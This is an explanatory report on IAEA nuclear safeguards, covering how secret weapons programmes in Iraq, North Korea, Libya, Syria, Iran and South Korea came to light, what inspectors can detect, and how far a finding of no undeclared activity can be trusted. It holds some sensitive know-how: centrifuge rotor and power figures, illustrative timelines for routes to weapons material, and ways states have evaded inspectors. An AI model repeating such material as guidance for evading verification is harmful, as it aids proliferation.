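The first inspection team arrived in May 1991. It found nearly all the declared fuel, some of which the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing and now readily pointed out. The team found no direct evidence of enrichment, because the Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings, burned records and scattered rubble from elsewhere. But at Tarmiya inspectors noticed an electricity supply far larger than the site needed for its declared purpose of making transformers.

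Three further pieces of evidence came together over the next few weeks:

- A defector who said he was an electrical engineer described a huge calutron project.
- Satellite images showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left.
- Veterans of the American wartime calutron programme studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya.

The discs were magnets, and in June a second team set out to find them. Iraqi guards kept the team out of one military camp for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another camp, near Fallujah. Guards again refused entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove after the convoy and photographed the equipment, although Iraqi security men fired at them. On 7 July Iraq declared its calutron, centrifuge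 and chemical enrichment work.

In September another team, acting on an intelligence tip, found the weapon programme's records in two buildings in central Baghdad. The records included design calculations for an implosion bomb. Iraq held the inspectors in a car park for four days to try to get the papers back, and admitted to weapons research the following month.

According to Tucker, Iraq used these admissions to disclose what it thought the inspectors already knew, so its declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. Even if everything in such a declaration is true, it adds little independent evidence that the declaration is complete.

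### The plan to use the inspected fuel

In August 1990, soon after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to build one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in the country's research reactor fuel, which IAEA inspectors had been counting for years. Scientists were to extract the uranium, enrich part of it further and finish a weapon within about six months.

According to figures from FAS, their unused fuel contained about 12.6 kilograms of uranium-235, half a significant quantity, and fuel that had already been in a reactor contained another 35.6 kilograms. The reactor-exposed fuel was harder to use because of its radioactivity. Together the two stocks held nearly two significant quantities.

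Iraq planned around the inspections. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the Iraqis later admitted that they had meant to take the fuel after the routine November 1990 inspection and have the weapon by April 1991. Inspections took place every six months, so the next would have been in about May. A fuel count then would certainly have revealed the loss, but on Iraq's schedule it would already have had the bomb. Albright thinks this schedule was unrealistic and Iraq would have needed until at least the summer. In that case, the count could have given a few months' warning, provided Iraq had let the inspectors in.

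The bombing in January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq had diverted the fuel. The inspectors who verified the fuel in May therefore had no reason to suspect the plan. Iraq kept it secret for four years, while inspectors had the right to go anywhere and question anyone. The plan came out only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Iraq's president Saddam Hussein and former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then hurried to disclose what he might reveal, handing over more than half a million pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over a thousand centrifuges.

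In the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995), Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, said the disclosures did not substantially alter his view that Iraq's programme was under control, while American officials questioned the agency's credibility because it had cleared Iraq a year earlier. Blix was largely right about equipment and buildings, most of which inspectors had destroyed by then, but the critics were right that unlimited access had not revealed Iraq's intentions. Some hardware was also missing. An investigation begun in 1994 led in November 1995 to a machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), the machine had been in Jordan since 1991, on its way to Iraq.

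### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its comprehensive agreement came into force only in April 1992. The following month it declared a reactor at Yongbyon and a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. North Korean engineers had built both facilities, largely from published Western designs. The Soviet Union had earlier provided training and a small research reactor.

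Within months the inspectors knew that North Korea's declaration was wrong. Separated plutonium accumulates americium, which let them measure its age, and samples from the plant showed that the North Koreans had separated plutonium on at least three occasions. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same batch. There had to be more plutonium, more waste, or both, but the samples could not show how much. American estimates of the missing plutonium ran up to about ten kilograms, enough for one or two bombs, on the assumption that North Korea had removed much of the reactor's fuel during a long shutdown in 1989.

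The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two apparent waste sites that North Korea had disguised. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, knows of only one other special inspection, in Romania in 1992, and argues that the IAEA has in practice forfeited the right by hardly ever using it. The dispute over the plutonium's history was not resolved. A conference resolution from the late 1990s, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, still urged North Korea to preserve the information needed to check its first declaration.

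North Korea is a later and even clearer example of capability acquired elsewhere. It shut down the Yongbyon reactor under a 1994 deal with the United States, and inspectors stayed there until the end of 2002, correctly reporting throughout that the reactor was not running. During those years North Korea obtained centrifuges and designs from the network of Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan. American intelligence detected the purchases, and the United States confronted North Korea about them in 2002. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme until 2009 and showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge hall in 2010.

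### Libya and Syria

Libya's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1980, and inspectors visited the Soviet-supplied research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli. In the 1980s Libyan scientists secretly irradiated small uranium samples there and separated tiny amounts of plutonium from some of them, and the inspectors did not notice. From 1997 Libya bought centrifuges from Khan's network, along with uranium gas to feed them and drawings of a nuclear weapon. It ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges but never got beyond testing a few.

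Western agencies had penetrated the network by then. In October 2003 American and British intelligence arranged for the authorities to stop the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya had been negotiating with both governments since March, and in December it announced that it would give up the programme. The IAEA learned of the programme only that month. Kelley, who took part in the inspections that followed, writes that Western agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with Khan but that the weapon drawings surprised them all.

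Syria's comprehensive safeguards agreement dated from 1992, and inspectors visited a very small research reactor near Damascus that China had supplied. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour, in the east of the country. In April 2008 the United States published photographs from inside the building and said it had been a reactor, built with North Korean help. IAEA inspectors first visited the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the rubble and put up another building. They took samples that contained particles of processed uranium.

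Syria said the building at Dair Alzour had been a conventional military site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and in 2025 it reported uranium particles from another location that it had linked to Dair Alzour. The inspected reactor near Damascus held about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium and had no known part in the project. Samples from that facility revealed some small unreported experiments, but only after the IAEA had begun investigating.

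### Iran's two enrichment plants

Iran's comprehensive agreement, in force since 1974, covered an American-supplied research reactor in Tehran and several small Chinese-supplied ones at Isfahan. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was an enrichment plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran had begun receiving the centrifuge designs and first components from Khan's network in 1987.

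Iran may not have breached its obligations by leaving Natanz undeclared, because the plant held no uranium in 2002 and Iran had not yet accepted a stricter rule that states must report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. That rule was adopted after Iraq's secret programme was discovered. Iran's earlier, smaller experiments were clearer violations. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general told its board that several safeguards issues with Iran needed clarifying, including one about Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said that it had only made centrifuge parts there and had never tested them with uranium.

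Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye until August 2003, by which time it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002, using some of the uranium it had secretly imported from China in 1991. Most of the more highly enriched particles had come from Pakistan on second-hand components.

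On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA by letter that it was building another enrichment plant, now known as Fordow. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom and that their intelligence agencies had been watching it for years. American officials believed Iran had written because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. Inspectors were visiting Natanz regularly at the time, but nothing they measured there had indicated that Fordow existed. Iran's own centrifuge industry, which had grown out of Khan's designs, supplied the machines for the new plant.

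### South Korea's experiments

South Korea's safeguards agreement dated from 1975 and covered a large civil nuclear industry. In August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, a small part of it to 77%. The Additional Protocol had just come into force in South Korea, and the government was preparing the fuller declaration it requires. The scientists had developed the equipment in their own laboratories, and the government said it had not known what they were doing.

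Inspectors had already found undeclared plutonium in the late 1990s, in samples from a disused, American-supplied research reactor in Seoul. South Korea later explained that scientists had separated less than a gram in an experiment there in 1982. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern about both experiments but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance.

### Counting what came first

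The table attributes each exposure to whoever first gave the IAEA, another government or the public specific and correct information about the undeclared work. If a country hid several things, the table uses the one that set off the wider investigation. An admission counts as the state's own disclosure only if nobody outside the state already had such information.

| Programme | Comprehensive agreement since | Inspected facilities | What the state had not declared | Source of the capability | First exposed by |
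|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 1972 | Two research reactors, fuel laboratory and store at Tuwaitha | Calutrons, centrifuges, 400 tonnes of uranium | Published American research, German specialists, foreign suppliers | Intelligence (defector and satellite images) |
| North Korea, 1992 | 1992 | Reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon | Earlier plutonium separation and waste | Own construction from published designs, Soviet training | Inspection (samples) |
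| Iran, 2002 | 1974 | Research reactors at Tehran and Isfahan | Natanz, centrifuge tests, imported uranium | Khan's network, uranium from China | Outside source (exile group) |
| Libya, 2003 | 1980 | Research reactor at Tajura | Centrifuges, uranium, weapon drawings | Khan's network | Intelligence |
| South Korea, 2004 | 1975 | Power and research reactors, laboratories | Laser enrichment, plutonium separation | Own laboratories | State disclosure |
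| Syria, 2007 | 1992 | Small research reactor near Damascus | Reactor near Dair Alzour | North Korea, according to the United States | Intelligence |
| Iran, 2009 | 1974 | Natanz, Isfahan and others | Fordow | Own industry, from Khan's designs | Intelligence |

Only Syria is beyond reasonable dispute. The Iraqi programme could count as an inspectors' discovery, because the defector's story made sense partly thanks to their photographs of Tarmiya. Libya and Iran's Fordow could count as disclosures by the state. In South Korea the inspectors' plutonium traces came years before the government's admission. American satellites had seen the Yongbyon plants before any inspector did, although they could not show how often North Korea had separated plutonium. Foreign agencies may also have known about Natanz before the exile group did. Resolving these doubts in different ways gives the following ranges:

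| First exposed by | Count | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Inspection | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| State disclosure | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Outside source | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding North Korea's centrifuges as an eighth programme would raise the number first exposed by intelligence to five. Counting fuel at a supplied reactor did not first expose any of the programmes, however the doubtful cases are classified.

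When inspectors were the first to find something, they found it where they already had access. Samples from Yongbyon revealed past activity at the plutonium plant there, and samples from Seoul revealed an experiment in the building where inspectors took them. At Tarmiya, inspectors had wartime powers to enter a site that Iraq had never declared as nuclear. Evidence from an inspected facility did not lead inspectors to an unknown plant elsewhere in any of the seven programmes. Seven is a small number, but this result would be expected if inspecting a plant rarely exposes a programme elsewhere.

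Inspectors have a much better record of confirming what others have pointed out. Samples from Kalaye Electric contradicted Iran's story and led to a confession. Samples taken at Dair Alzour after Syria had removed the building supported the American account. In Iraq, Baute lists particle analysis among the techniques that uncovered most of the programme before the 1995 defection. Exile groups and foreign agencies can be wrong or self-interested, and governments are reluctant to impose penalties on the basis of a press conference or photographs alone, but the IAEA's board could rely on measurements by the agency's own staff.

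Intelligence performed less well than its first place in the count might suggest. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies had missed nine years of Iraqi work on calutrons. Davis and Kay call this a major error that the IAEA and independent experts shared. The agencies also had little opportunity to help inspectors, because the IAEA's policy before 1991 was not to work with intelligence agencies.

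### Programmes that nobody found

The count includes only programmes that came to light, so it cannot show how likely any method is to expose one. Intelligence agencies were first to expose four of these seven. That is 57% of the period's secret programmes if there were no others, but 20% if there were twenty, and the table would be the same in both cases.

The table would have been empty in mid-1990, although five of the six countries had already begun secret work. South Korea had separated plutonium in 1982, and Iran had been buying centrifuge technology for three years. In its later reports on Iraq, the IAEA accepted that some uncertainty is inevitable when checking a whole country for things that are easy to hide.

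Some missing cases make inspection look less effective than it is. If a government gave up the idea of a secret programme for fear of inspectors, there would be no case to count. Minor violations that inspectors quietly settled with a state may also be missing, since few outsiders would have heard of them.

How closely a country is watched also affects whether its programme is found. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran were all adversaries of the United States when their programmes came to light, and American agencies were watching them closely. South Korea, an ally, disclosed its own enrichment experiment. The four intelligence successes are therefore weak evidence about how soon anyone would find a secret programme in a friendly country. Iraq was on better terms with Washington for most of the 1980s, when it was at war with Iran, and Davis and Kay suggest that this may have made its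 programme easier to hide.

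## How do inspectors look for activities that were not declared?

Inspectors look for undeclared activities by comparing what a state has declared with other evidence, such as satellite images, trade records and dust samples. They question the state about anything that does not fit, then visit and take samples if the answer is unsatisfactory. They do not search countries building by building. Hans Blix told the IAEA's board in December 1991, a few months after the discoveries in Iraq, that inspectors need information about where to look.

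A formula in the safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) helps to explain why. Inspectors use it to decide how many containers to check in a store of N containers. If a state would have to empty D of them to get enough material for a weapon, and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing the theft, they must check

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

If the state would have to empty 10 of 200 containers, inspectors who check 42 have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. To have the same chance of finding one secret plant in a country with 10,000 industrial buildings, they would have to visit 9,000. If a tip narrows the search to 20 buildings, they would have to visit 18.

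### What an ordinary agreement allows

Inspectors on routine visits under a comprehensive safeguards agreement see very little of the country. The model text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), limits them to agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records. It also limits routine inspection of a reactor to one-sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days, the same limit as in Iraq's agreement. A building with no declared material gets no routine inspection.

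The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it decides that the information it has, including the state's own explanations, is not enough for it to fulfil its responsibilities. The IAEA and the state must consult at once, and inspectors may then get access to other places "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the IAEA's board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and demand it without waiting for any dispute procedure to finish. If the state still refuses, the board can find that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, and report this to the UN Security Council. The board took both steps over North Korea's waste sites in 1993. It could do so without proving that North Korea had a weapon, but it could not open the sites.

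The IAEA's board holds that the agency must check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) traces a series of board decisions on this back to 1992. A few states have argued that an ordinary agreement lets the agency check only what a state has declared, but the agreement's negotiators rejected a proposal to limit inspection in that way. The board's reading of the text is the better one, although the agreement gives the agency few ways to check for completeness.

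One simple improvement was the stricter rule on reporting new plants, known as modified Code 3.1, which Iran had not yet accepted when Natanz was exposed. The rule is in a technical annex to each agreement and requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it or authorises its construction. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), the old 180-day deadline did not give the IAEA enough time to prepare.

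For a plant that takes four years to build, the change gives inspectors about three and a half years of extra notice. It also makes satellite images more useful, because an unreported building site is now itself a breach. Under the old rule, a state could answer a photograph of a half-built enrichment plant by saying that its report was not yet due.

A state can still try to withdraw from the modified code. Iran accepted it in February 2003 but told the IAEA in March 2007 that it was returning to the old rule, according to the agency's legal adviser (2009). Iran's legal case was weak, because the model agreement allows changes to the annexes containing the code only if both sides agree. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that campaigns for pressure on Iran, reported that Iran was still refusing to apply the code.

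In 1993, the IAEA began a wider review called Programme 93+2. In 1995, its board approved the measures that needed no new legal authority, according to *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* by Larrimore, a retired IAEA official. Inspectors could now take environmental samples in places they already had a right to visit. Analysts also began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of judging each facility separately. Larrimore had helped write the facility rules the agency introduced in 1991. He still defends them for states that keep their obligations, but accepts that they were not enough for cases like Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

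### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA needed states' consent for the rest of its plan, and in May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol. A state that brings one into force must declare much more than its nuclear material:

- state-funded or state-authorised research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- the manufacture of listed items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and the construction of hot cells;
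- every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map;
- uranium mines and concentration plants, with their capacity and the country's annual output;
- stocks of ore concentrate above ten tonnes of uranium at one location;
- exports of listed equipment, and imports of it if the IAEA asks;
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The listed equipment relates to enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Iraq's 200,000 pounds of yellowcake would have been far above the ten-tonne threshold.

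The protocol does not cover everything a weapons programme needs. Its definition of fuel-cycle research leaves out theoretical and basic science and does not mention weapon design. A state need only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the IAEA of private research, and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. The information can also be old when it arrives. States update most of it by 15 May for the previous calendar year, so a state that follows the rules could start making rotor tubes in January and report it 16 months later. Exporting states report each quarter's shipments within 60 days of the quarter's end, so a shipment can go unreported for up to five months.

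The protocol also gives inspectors what it calls complementary access. How much they may do depends on the kind of place:

| Place | Reason for access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | To check that nothing is undeclared | Look, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Declared mines, ore-concentrate stocks, exempted material and certain waste | To check that nothing is undeclared | Look, count and measure material, take samples, examine records |
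| Declared research or manufacturing elsewhere | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look, take samples, use detectors, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other place the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and use detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter |

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice and explains why it wants access. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site, they can ask to enter another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. When the IAEA has a question, it must normally let the state answer before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state may escort the inspectors. It may also arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can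 still do their job.

Two details favour a state with something to hide. First, the state draws the boundary of each nuclear site, although it must include certain connected installations, such as those for treating waste. A laboratory just outside the boundary falls under the slower rules. Second, if the state says that it cannot provide access to an undeclared place, it need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency through access to neighbouring places or by other means.

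The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted 144 states with a protocol in force by the end of 2025, plus Euratom, the European nuclear authority. Of the six countries with secret programmes described earlier, Iraq, Libya and South Korea have one in force. Iran signed in 2003 but has never ratified it, and neither North Korea nor Syria has signed. The protocol is voluntary, so a government can avoid these inspections by not joining, though doing so raises suspicion.

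### What inspectors can learn from dust

People who handle uranium spread microscopic particles of it, even in clean and well-run plants. Inspectors collect them by swipe sampling, which the IAEA's glossary describes in some detail:

1. Two people take the samples. One touches the cloths, and the other handles everything else. They first swipe their own hands and clothes, so that the laboratory can tell whether they brought uranium in with them.
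2. The collector wipes several ultraclean cloths over one spot, or over several spots to cover a larger area.
3. The laboratory screens each sample with gamma-ray and X-ray instruments for radioactivity, uranium and plutonium.
4. In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve a whole cloth and measure how much uranium and plutonium it holds and the average mix of isotopes.
5. In particle analysis, they pick out single specks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. They knock atoms off each speck with an ion beam and sort those atoms by mass.

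Particle analysis is much better than measuring the whole sample at finding a trace of secret work among dust from legitimate work. Suppose a cloth picks up ten billionths of a gram of reactor-grade uranium, enriched to 4%, and a single oxide particle containing about five trillionths of a gram of uranium enriched to 90%. The particle would raise the average enrichment on the cloth from 4% to only 4.04%. An analyst could easily overlook that change, but measuring the particle alone would clearly show that it is weapon-grade.

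The laboratory can determine more than the uranium's enrichment. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, reacts with damp air and leaves particles containing fluorine, so fluorine in a particle suggests that somebody handled the gas. The rarer uranium isotopes can show whether the uranium has been through a reactor. Inspectors also keep the results from earlier visits as a baseline and follow up anything that differs from the declared work.

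Dating a particle is harder, and laboratories are still developing methods. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 at a known rate, so the amount of thorium shows how long ago the uranium was last purified. But a particle of 90% enriched uranium of the size described contains only about 3,600 thorium atoms after ten years. If an instrument registers one atom in a hundred, it counts 36, and chance variation alone makes the age uncertain by nearly two years either way. A particle enriched to 4% contains far less uranium-234 and would give a count of about one. A reliable date would help inspectors distinguish a current programme from an abandoned one, or from contamination on second-hand equipment.

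Swipes miss anything that has not yet touched uranium. A workshop can make a thousand centrifuges and spin them empty without leaving any uranium particles. A state can also repaint walls and replace floors to remove traces, although Iran's renovation of Kalaye Electric did not remove them all. Plutonium work in sealed hot cells may leave few traces outside them.

A positive sample shows that uranium was present at an undeclared location, but not how much there was or where it went. The state may be the only source of that information. The IAEA (2023) was still asking Iran for "technically credible explanations" of man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations, and for the current location of the material or contaminated equipment.

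Laboratories can measure their own accuracy by analysing particles of known composition. It is much harder to measure how often the whole process, from choosing a building to reading the result, would expose a secret plant, because that would require testing the process on a known number of secret plants.

### Sampling a whole region

The protocol also provides for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points to look for releases from a facility whose location they do not know. This would come closest to searching a whole country, which Blix thought impossible. The IAEA cannot use it until the board approves the method and its procedures, which it has not done.

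Sampling the air far from a site would detect some activities better than others. When a plant dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is difficult to trap and drifts a long way. Other countries' reprocessing plants also release it, so analysts have to separate a small local plume from a changing background and trace the wind back to the source. Centrifuge plants release very little uranium because they run below atmospheric pressure, so leaks tend to draw air in rather than let uranium out.

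The cost depends on how far away a station can detect a release. A country 1,000 kilometres square needs 25 stations if each can cover a square 200 kilometres across, but 400 if each can cover only 50 kilometres, and somebody has to collect and analyse samples from all of them for years. The useful range may be even shorter for centrifuges, so the board has good reason to hesitate.

### Satellites, trade and other people's information

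Analysts compare new satellite images of a site with old ones, much as inspectors compare new swipes with a baseline. They also check the images against the map the state has declared, looking for new buildings, fences, power lines, cooling equipment or piles of earth from a tunnel. Infrared images can show heat. Analysts need another reason to think a building is nuclear, because almost any factory could have a fence and a large roof.

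Reactors are easier to detect than centrifuge plants. A reactor that makes 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, one significant quantity, produces roughly 30 megawatts of heat, which has to go into a river, a cooling tower or the air. A centrifuge plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could make a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium in about a year. Even at 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, which is high for a good modern centrifuge, the machines would draw less than 60 kilowatts on average, which is less than a large supermarket can use. Such a plant could fit into an ordinary industrial building, and inspectors could not find it by looking for unusual power lines like the ones at Tarmiya.

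Trade data can provide evidence before a plant exists. Under the protocol, exporting states tell the IAEA what listed equipment they have shipped and where it went. The agency can ask the importing state to confirm a shipment, and the state has 60 days to reply. If the importer denies receiving the equipment, or the equipment does not match any declared activity, analysts can investigate the inconsistency. They can also look for combinations of goods, since vacuum pumps, frequency converters and special steel are more suspicious together than separately.

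Many purchases are missing from these reports. An exporter outside the protocol has no duty to report, smugglers do not declare their cargo, and the list covers equipment specially designed for nuclear work but leaves out most of the general-purpose goods that a plant also needs. National customs records cover more goods, but usually in categories too broad to distinguish rotor-grade steel from other alloys. The IAEA therefore also asks companies to tell it about suspicious enquiries, including those they turned down. This works only if sales staff recognise a strange order and are willing to report it.

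Open sources can fill some of these gaps, because scientists publish papers, companies advertise jobs, and ministries announce contracts. If a state institute publishes work on laser enrichment that is missing from the state's research declaration, the IAEA can ask why. Analysts miss whatever a government keeps unpublished, and the only sign of such work may be that a group of scientists suddenly stops publishing.

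Intelligence from other governments can be far more specific, but a government may have its own reasons for providing it. Blix told the board in 1991 that the agency should examine such information critically, and that refusing all of it would be a worse mistake than risking deception. In March 2003, for example, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its staff had established this by checking names, dates and letterheads.

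Analysts also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the starting estimate is 10%, as before, and there are two signs, each five times as likely if a state has a secret programme as if it does not. The first sign raises the estimate to 36%. If the second is independent of the first, it raises the estimate to 74%, but if it is only a newspaper repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 36%. A satellite image that looks suspicious only because an informant pointed to the building is somewhere between these two cases.

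### Ranking the routes to weapons material

Inspectors have limited time, so the IAEA also asks how a particular state could get weapons material most quickly. In acquisition path analysis, its analysts list every plausible way the state could use its existing materials and skills to get enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon. They break each route into steps, estimate how long each step would take, and work out what inspectors could observe at each one. Shorter routes generally get more inspection. The analysts are not supposed to guess whether the state wants a weapon, and Larrimore recalls the guiding principle as "differentiation without discrimination".

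A hypothetical state has one supplied power reactor, no declared enrichment, and scientists with some experience of handling used fuel. A company there imports ten tonnes of very strong steel suitable for centrifuges. If a programme built its secret plants in parallel and did not touch the supplied reactor until they were ready, a route would take the longest construction time plus the processing time that follows.

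The estimates below are illustrative. Before the import, analysts assume that an enrichment plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would take 60 months to build. After the import, they assume 24 months, because the state may have a working centrifuge design. A plant to extract plutonium would take 24 months to build, and a secret reactor would take 60.

| Route | Months before import | Months after import | Months between touching the reactor or its fuel and having weapons material |
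|---|---|---|---|
| Take fresh fuel and enrich it further | 65 | 29 | 5 |
| Take used fuel and extract plutonium | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| Irradiate undeclared uranium in the supplied reactor and extract plutonium | 39 | 39 | 15 |
| Enrich undeclared natural uranium | 74 | 38 | Never touches them |
| Build a secret reactor and extract plutonium | 75 | 75 | Never touches them |

Before the import, the used fuel clearly deserves the most attention. Afterwards, fresh fuel is almost as quick a route to weapons material. The IAEA normally aims to detect the loss of low-enriched fuel within a year, but the state could now turn that fuel into weapon-grade uranium in five months. Inspectors would need to count the fresh fuel every few months or monitor it with seals and cameras.

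The import has shortened the fourth route from 74 months to 38. More counting would not help inspectors detect that route, so they have to look for the workshop, the source of uranium and the plant that turns the uranium into gas. An analysis like this depends heavily on its assumptions. If the state had already owned a secret centrifuge design, the 74 months in the table would have been wrong from the start, and inspectors would have given the route too little attention.

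### From a shipment of steel to a conclusion

The steel is suspicious because a centrifuge works better the faster its wall moves, and the wall has to survive. In a thin spinning cylinder of density ρ, the stress equals ρv², where v is the speed of the wall. The highest speed a material of strength σ can stand is therefore

v = √(σ/ρ)

US export rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, describe the maraging steel used in centrifuges as capable of a strength of at least 1.95 gigapascals. At a density of 8,000 kilograms per cubic metre, that strength limits the speed of a rotor's wall to about 490 metres a second. A rotor made of ordinary structural steel would burst at around 240. But rocket makers and aircraft companies also buy maraging steel for its strength, so the purchase could be innocent or part of a missile programme.

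Suppose the invented state has an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol's list includes finished rotor tubes but not raw steel, so the IAEA learns of the shipment only because the exporter's government tells it. Analysts first work out what the shipment could make. If each machine needs ten kilograms of steel, including waste, and does 5 SWU a year, ten tonnes would be enough for 1,000 machines, which together would do the 5,000 SWU a year in the table. Analysts then check whether the company has made aircraft parts before, what else it has imported and whether its buildings have changed.

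The IAEA then asks the state what the steel is for, and the state replies that the company makes landing gear. If the answer does not resolve the question, the agency can visit the workshop on 24 hours' notice. Because the state has never declared the workshop as a maker of nuclear equipment, inspectors are at first allowed only to take environmental samples. They have no right to demand the company's production and shipping records, which they could have examined at a declared centrifuge workshop.

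The swipes from the workshop show no uranium. On the earlier illustrative figures, the steel raised the estimated chance of a secret programme from 10% to 36%. If 30% of such programmes would have left uranium in the workshop, the clean result lowers that chance to 28%. The change is small because a state does not need to bring uranium to a place where it only makes rotors.

The steel itself would be much better evidence. The protocol lets a state offer more access than it requires, so an innocent state can invite inspectors to weigh the remaining bars, the scrap and the finished landing gear. If 90% of states with a secret programme could not account for all ten tonnes, and innocent states always could, a full account would lower the estimated probability of a secret programme from 28% to about 4%. The IAEA would then probably consider the question answered but keep monitoring the company's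 imports.

Suppose instead that the laboratory finds particles enriched to 4% that contain fluorine. They probably did not come from the reactor, because its fuel is a solid oxide sealed in metal tubes. They could have come from second-hand machinery, so the IAEA would ask where the company bought its machines and compare the particles with samples from the seller. The inspectors could now look around the workshop. If the state could not explain the particles, the IAEA would ask for the uranium or the contaminated equipment, and for access to wherever it had gone.

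At that stage a state can stop cooperating, and the IAEA then has to rely on a special inspection and its board. This can take far longer than the technical work. In 2019 inspectors took the first of the samples that led to the questions to Iran, and the board found Iran in non-compliance over its undeclared material in June 2025. The invented state would need 38 months to enrich natural uranium for its first weapon, or 29 months if it used the reactor's fresh fuel instead.

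## How far can a finding that nothing is hidden be trusted?

Trust in a finding that a state is hiding nothing should depend largely on how much access inspectors had, and the finding loses value once that access ends. In South Africa in the 1990s and Iraq in 2003, inspectors could go almost anywhere, and later evidence supported their conclusions. In Iran, inspectors can no longer say where the declared stock of enriched uranium is.

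### What the broader conclusion claims

The IAEA's strongest finding about a state is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities during the year. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) explains that the agency can draw this conclusion only for a state that faithfully applies both its comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

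For each state, a team of inspectors and analysts checks the year's evidence for signs that the state diverted declared material, misused a declared plant, or had undeclared material or activities. Senior staff review the team's findings. If there are no such signs and the team has settled its open questions, the agency draws the conclusion for that year. It repeats the process every year.

When the inspection team finds no indication of undeclared activity, the IAEA concludes that there was none. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, and the IAEA publishes no estimate of how likely the team would have been to see an indication if there had been something to find.

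A broader conclusion also changes how often inspectors visit. If a state has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, its used fuel is less of a worry, so the agency can extend the normal interval for checking that fuel from three months to a year. A mistaken conclusion would also weaken the checks on used fuel, because a state with a hidden plant could extract the plutonium before the next check.

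The agency's figures for 2025 cover 190 states. The breakdown below comes from *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), gives the same totals of 75 and 63.

| States in 2025 | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
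| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 11 | No conclusion |
| Iran | 1 | Reported on separately |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Listed material and facilities remained in peaceful use |
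| The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

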